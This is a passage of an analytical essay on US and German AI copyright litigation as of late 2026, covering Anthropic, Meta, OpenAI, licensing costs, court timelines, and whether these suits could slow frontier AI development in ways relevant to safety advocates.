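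Other readers worried that Anthropic was the company being punished. Two commenters on Lovely's newsletter wanted it to survive, one of them out of concern for "the pace of safety" without it. Lovely observed that Anthropic seemed to have tried harder than some richer competitors to avoid using copyrighted work without paying. It had bought and scanned books, which no rival had publicly done, and it had less capital than the other leading developers.

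The worry is reasonable, though Anthropic started buying books only after it had pirated millions. Matthew Barnett argued in 2022 that copyright rules would favour safer kinds of AI only by coincidence, and the same applies to penalties. Meta also downloaded pirated books, with Mark Zuckerberg's involvement, yet it defeated the training claim against it in the same month that Alsup sent Anthropic to trial. The amounts the two companies paid depended on the judge, the plaintiffs' evidence and whether there was a class, not on how carefully either company handled dangerous capabilities.

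Financial pressure might make a careful developer less careful, because a developer that needs money quickly has less freedom to refuse investors it distrusts. Days after Alsup approved the class, Amodei told staff in a memo that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich "dictators". Lovely called the timing striking. The reason Amodei gave was the amount of capital available there, and nothing shows that the lawsuit caused the decision.

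### Judge Chhabria on whether copyright could stop AI

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative but, unlike Alsup, judged the downloading by its ultimate purpose, so the authors did not win separately on the piracy. A claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them remained open.

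Chhabria considered three ways training might reduce the authors' income. Meta's Llama model might reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them. The authors might lose licence fees, but he thought this argument was circular, because anyone who objects to an unpaid use can say they lost the fee for it. Finally, the model might dilute the market by helping people produce large numbers of competing works. He found this theory much more promising and expected authors with good evidence of dilution to win often.

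Such evidence is hard to collect. The authors would have had to show that Llama could write books like theirs, that readers bought those books instead, and how many sales this cost them. They would also have had to compare Llama with a model trained without copyrighted books, since training on those books accounts only for the difference between the two. This could become harder as models trained on free text improve, because authors could then trace less harm to the copying. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on sales after the release of Llama 3.

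Meta also argued that a ruling against it would badly harm the public interest. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse rulings would "stop this technology in its tracks". He expected developers to pay for the books they needed. He reasoned that if they used public domain works instead, they did not need the copyrighted ones so badly. He thought AI companies might "move somewhat more slowly or make somewhat less money" either way.

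This is the most direct answer a judge has given to the hope that copyright could slow AI, and that judge thought training without permission would often be illegal. But the answer was a prediction, and neither side had tried to measure the delay. Its length depends largely on how much permission costs.

### The price of permission

Meta first tried to license books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, and the company approached several major publishers. Some ignored it, and only one quoted a price. The right to license books for AI training generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers, and no organisation could negotiate for all the authors. In spring 2023, after the matter was escalated to Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on Library Genesis instead. Chhabria expected publishers to acquire the rights from authors once developers could no longer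 use books without paying.

A few licence prices have since become public. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors a three-year deal to let a technology company train on selected books for $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. But Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild told NPR that licences are still rare because the big AI companies are all in litigation over training.

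The HarperCollins price allows a rough estimate of licensing costs at frontier scale. Alsup wrote that Anthropic would need hundreds of thousands of books for a model trained mostly on other text, and millions for one trained on books alone. At $5,000 per book for three years, licensing the 482,460 works in the *Bartz* class would cost $2.4 billion, or about $800 million a year. Licensing three million would cost $15 billion, or $5 billion a year.

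For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, and budgets have grown since. Zuckerberg has said that Meta will invest "hundreds of billions of dollars" in AI. The richest companies could therefore afford the smaller library without much difficulty. They would have to weigh the larger one against other spending, though a developer buying in bulk would surely pay less than $5,000 for an obscure book.

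These prices also depend on developers needing permission. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy three million hardbacks at $30 each for $90 million, scan them and train on them indefinitely. No company would pay $15 billion for a three-year licence to the same books unless it feared that a higher court would disagree with him, or wanted material that bookshops don't sell, such as unpublished archives or a steady supply of news.

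Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel arrived at much larger sums in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (2025). They estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models, released between 2016 and 2024, from scratch. Even at low wages, the data would have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the model. If owners could charge anything like that, licensing would stop frontier AI at its present scale. But the estimate is better evidence of how much unpaid labour developers rely on than of what a licence would cost. The text already exists, an author can license the same book to several developers, and competition among owners pushes prices down.

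### Doing without the disputed books

Copyright owners can charge only as much as their work adds to a model's value. Books were the cheapest source of good writing, but Judge Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books, or any books, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and electricity.

In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Raffel and colleagues tested how well language models perform when trained on text that is openly licensed or in the public domain. They gathered eight terabytes of such text and trained two models with seven billion parameters each. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing power.

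This shows that a developer can build a competent language model without taking anyone's work. It does not show that frontier developers could do the same without making their models worse, because both Llama models date from 2023 and frontier models use far more computing power and data. Chhabria thought that a model trained only on public domain books would probably lag well behind one trained on copyrighted books as well. Judging by this comparison, a ban on unlicensed text would have delayed small models by perhaps two years rather than ending their development.

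Developers can also train on the output of other models, a technique called distillation. NPR reported that Chinese companies often do this with leading American models instead of training directly on pirated books. A distilled model may benefit from books its developer never copied, which makes it much harder for authors to bring a claim against that developer.

### Who could afford the licences

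In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Meta in *Kadrey*, argued that expensive licences would help the largest technology companies keep their lead. Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar argument earlier.

The prices above support much of this argument. A bill of $800 million a year would be a small part of Meta's AI spending but would exclude almost any new company. Newcomers could train on the Common Pile instead, but they would lag behind rivals who had both the free text and the licensed books. The argument is weaker for companies that need only a narrow range of works. A start-up building a tool for gardeners, for example, would not have to license half a million novels.

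If licence fees drove out smaller developers, governments might find it easier to supervise the few that remained. But those few would also have the most money for computing power and would have bought the data they needed to keep scaling.

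## 2026: the undecided cases and where safety advocates stand now

A group of lawsuits in New York against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft is the largest test of whether developers need licences at all. The judge had not ruled by late November 2026.

### The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI

When the New York Times sued in December 2023, it asked for damages, a permanent injunction and the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contained its articles. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the federal courts combined a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations all asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the facts are not in real dispute.

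OpenAI argues that its models learn facts and patterns of language from articles and almost never repeat the text. An expert it hired searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 passages copied word for word from the publishers' articles, or one for every 830,000 conversations, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The publishers' experts found even lower rates, and the longest passage anyone identified had 43 words. The publishers' experts also used more than 250 million prompts to try to force the models to repeat articles. By OpenAI's account, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 per cent of the text of each.

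The publishers emphasise how much OpenAI copied. They claim rights in more than 10.8 million articles, about six million of them from the Times, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. OpenAI replies that the publishers' own experts think it trained on only 6.3 million. One of OpenAI's sources was a research collection of 1.8 million Times articles, licensed only for non-commercial use.

Both sets of figures could be accurate, because they measure different things. A low rate of repetition does not defeat a training claim, but it matters to fair use, since a 43-word passage is unlikely to lead readers to cancel a newspaper subscription.

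The publishers therefore also rely on dilution, the theory that Judge Chhabria favoured in *Kadrey*. They calculate that generating a million 500-word news articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800, and they point to an operation that runs 200 AI-written publications with four employees. These examples show that imitation is cheap, but not how many readers the Times has lost to it. An economist hired by OpenAI compared the browsing of individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. The Times also passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, but this is weaker evidence than the economist's study because the paper might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Much of the publishers' evidence on traffic is redacted.

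Judge Stein must also decide whether to count statutory damages for each article, as the publishers want, or for each issue of a newspaper. The Times's claims cover articles from 1928 to 2024, a period in which a daily paper would print about 35,000 issues. The table shows how much this choice would change the damages if OpenAI infringed every work.

| Works counted | Number | Minimum, at $750 each | Maximum if wilful, at $150,000 each |
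|---|---|---|---|
| Times issues | 35,000 | $26 million | $5.3 billion |
| Times articles | 6.03 million | $4.5 billion | $905 billion |
| All publishers' articles | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $1.6 trillion |

The real totals would be lower, because the publishers may not be able to prove that OpenAI copied every article or that each one qualifies for statutory damages. The Times is asking for judgment now only on articles that closely match OpenAI's copies, and would leave the others to a jury. Even so, counting by article raises the minimum from a negligible sum for OpenAI to several times what Anthropic paid in *Bartz*.

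### The authors' case, and how slowly the courts move

Novelists, other writers and the Authors Guild are suing OpenAI before the same judge. They say that OpenAI employees downloaded books from the shadow library Library Genesis in 2018 and later downloaded more. According to the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), OpenAI called two of its book collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2" internally but renamed them "Books1" and "Books2" in its paper on GPT-3. If this is true, the LessWrong commenter who suspected in 2022 that GPT-3 was trained on pirated books was right.

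The authors ask Stein to rule separately on the downloading, as Judge Alsup did in *Bartz*. They also argue that AI-written books are flooding the market, though the share of new books they attribute to AI is redacted. Their motion covers 194 works, so statutory damages could not exceed $29.1 million. As in *Bartz*, a serious financial threat would require a class with many more authors.

Judge Stein has struck newer models from the authors' claims. His ruling on the older models could still influence later cases about the newer ones, because OpenAI would presumably defend their training the same way. But an order that stopped OpenAI from selling the older models would have little effect on the company if its customers had already moved to newer ones.

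This is likely because developers release models much faster than courts decide cases. GPT-4 had been out for nine months when the Times sued. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a year before the parties asked for summary judgment, and has released newer models since. In late November 2026, the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) announced that the two sides had finished their written arguments and that the court would schedule a hearing. After the judge rules, the losing side can appeal.

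Most of the other AI cases approaching a fair use ruling had also extended their schedules at least once by February 2026, according to *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026), a post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. A final judgment against OpenAI, with all appeals finished, looks unlikely before December 2027, when the five years in Matthew Barnett's exception end.

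### The first appeals court ruling

Thomson Reuters sued the start-up ROSS Intelligence in 2020, and a federal appeals court decided the fair use question in September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described this as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The appeal concerned only part of the case, so the dispute was not fully resolved after six years.

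ROSS had built a search engine for lawyers. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions that answered it well or badly. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for Westlaw, its legal research service. ROSS advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

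The court ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's.

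The ruling helps authors less than it first appears to. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's program was not generative AI, since it only returned passages from existing court opinions. OpenAI can argue that its models write new text and serve many purposes besides news. The publishers can reply that people use ChatGPT to get the news, which makes it partly a direct competitor. The decision also does not bind Judge Stein or the judges in California, because their courts are in other appellate circuits.

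### The US government's argument about foreign competitors

On 3 September 2026, the day before the New York motions, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI's fair use defence. It warned that a ruling requiring licences for training could slow American AI development, strengthen foreign competitors and leave the market to companies that can afford large licence fees, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The department wants courts to treat training separately from what a chatbot shows the public.

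The government and advocates of a slowdown agree that copyright could delay American AI but disagree about whether that would be bad. However, the government's forecast is not strong evidence that the delay would be long. Licence prices so far suggest that the leading companies could pay, and the government itself assumes that some of them would when it worries about concentration.

The point about foreign competitors is harder for safety advocates. China has the strongest AI companies outside the United States, and a US ruling would not directly stop them from training on the same books. An American slowdown could therefore narrow the gap and make both sides feel more rushed. It might also slow the Chinese companies somewhat, because many of them train on the output of leading American models, but how much depends on how heavily they rely on those models.

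The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, offered Judge Stein a compromise, agreeing that OpenAI's training was probably fair use but arguing that ChatGPT probably infringes when it fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A ruling along those lines might bring publishers some money, but developers could go on training as before.

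### The music publishers against Anthropic

Universal Music, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over the lyrics of more than 500 songs. Judge Eumi Lee, who hears the case in California, was due to hear arguments on fair use in July 2026 but heard them in October. She appeared open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a second hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She did not rule at either hearing.

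Music publishers brought a second, much larger suit over more than 20,000 songs. They valued it at $3 billion, the statutory maximum for 20,000 works. On 4 November 2026, a judge dismissed their claims against Anthropic and Dario Amodei but allowed them to file a revised complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

Sony Music and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic around the start of September 2026, a year after the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion in *Bartz*. They argue that a settlement of that size does not deter the company. Anthropic's later fundraising supports that argument, although much of the disputed copying may have happened before the settlement. The complaint covers lyrics and sheet music that Anthropic allegedly took from websites, datasets and printed copies that it cut up and scanned, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music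 Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. Judge Alsup allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought, so the suit may show whether another judge agrees with him.

Rights holders filed eight more AI copyright suits in November 2026 alone, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026). More suits raise developers' legal costs and the chance of a ruling against one of them, but they also make it easier for companies to treat copyright claims as a normal business expense.

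### Would a court stop a frontier model?

The orders against AI developers described so far have been narrow. In the first music case, Anthropic agreed to keep safeguards against infringing outputs, which let it continue training. The publishers also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending, to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics. Judge Lee refused in March 2025. She found the request too broad, according to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*, and was not persuaded that Anthropic was causing irreparable harm by weakening the market for licences. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that she did not want to define that market before it was settled whether training was fair use.

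A German court has gone further by treating lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised as copies inside the models. The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 in a suit by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025*. If other courts agreed, copyright owners would have a better argument for orders against the models themselves. But the case concerned only nine songs, and OpenAI could appeal. GEMA's business is selling licences, so it has more reason to want payment than the withdrawal of a model.

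The New York Times would find it hard to get a broader order in the United States. It already licenses its work to another AI company, so OpenAI can argue that money would compensate the newspaper. Judge Stein must also consider the public interest, and OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models. The government's filing would help OpenAI on this point. The judge could instead order OpenAI to delete its copies of the articles, pay damages and negotiate a licence.

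The publishers have a better chance of an injunction against particular conduct, such as displaying paywalled articles, and OpenAI could comply by changing the product. An order to destroy a model would be far more disruptive, but the September motions are about liability, so the judge would not consider that request until the publishers had won. By then the models would be years old.

### What safety organisations have said

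Safety organisations could take a public position in the New York cases inexpensively by asking the court to accept an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Judge Stein accepted 56 of them on 6 November 2026. Publishers, actors and screenwriters supported the plaintiffs, as did others with no copyright business to protect, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and several library associations supported OpenAI.

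Hendrix names many of those who filed briefs, but he does not name six prominent groups that campaign or do research on AI safety: PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. His list is incomplete, so some of them may have filed. A group could also have stayed out because it had no lawyers to spare, thought other work more urgent, or did not want to take sides. Their absence from the list is therefore no evidence that they oppose the suits, and their current positions remain unclear. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that works on AI regulation more broadly, filed a brief without declaring a side.

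A group's work with artists on other matters would not settle the question either. For example, it could join them in backing a bill that makes developers disclose their training data while believing that the training itself is fair use. It could also join a coalition against a law that shields AI companies from regulation. Supporting a lawsuit implies the more specific belief that the company broke the law, or at least that the court should rule against it.

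Writers' earlier statements may not reflect what they think now. Remmelt Ellen was still following the suits closely in March 2025, when he shared his map of them. Someone who accepted Barnett's objections in 2022 could reach a different conclusion today under his exception, if they now expect very powerful AI sooner.

A safety group that openly supported the plaintiffs would have little to say about fair use, because the danger of more capable AI does not obviously fit any of the four factors. But if the plaintiffs win and ask for an injunction, the judge will have to consider the public interest. OpenAI will say an order would deprive people of a useful product, and a safety group could answer that slower development would also benefit the public. The pretext objection would not apply, because the group would be giving its real reason for wanting the order. It would still have to persuade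 the judge to weigh a disputed future danger against a product people already use, with the US government arguing that a slowdown would itself be harmful.
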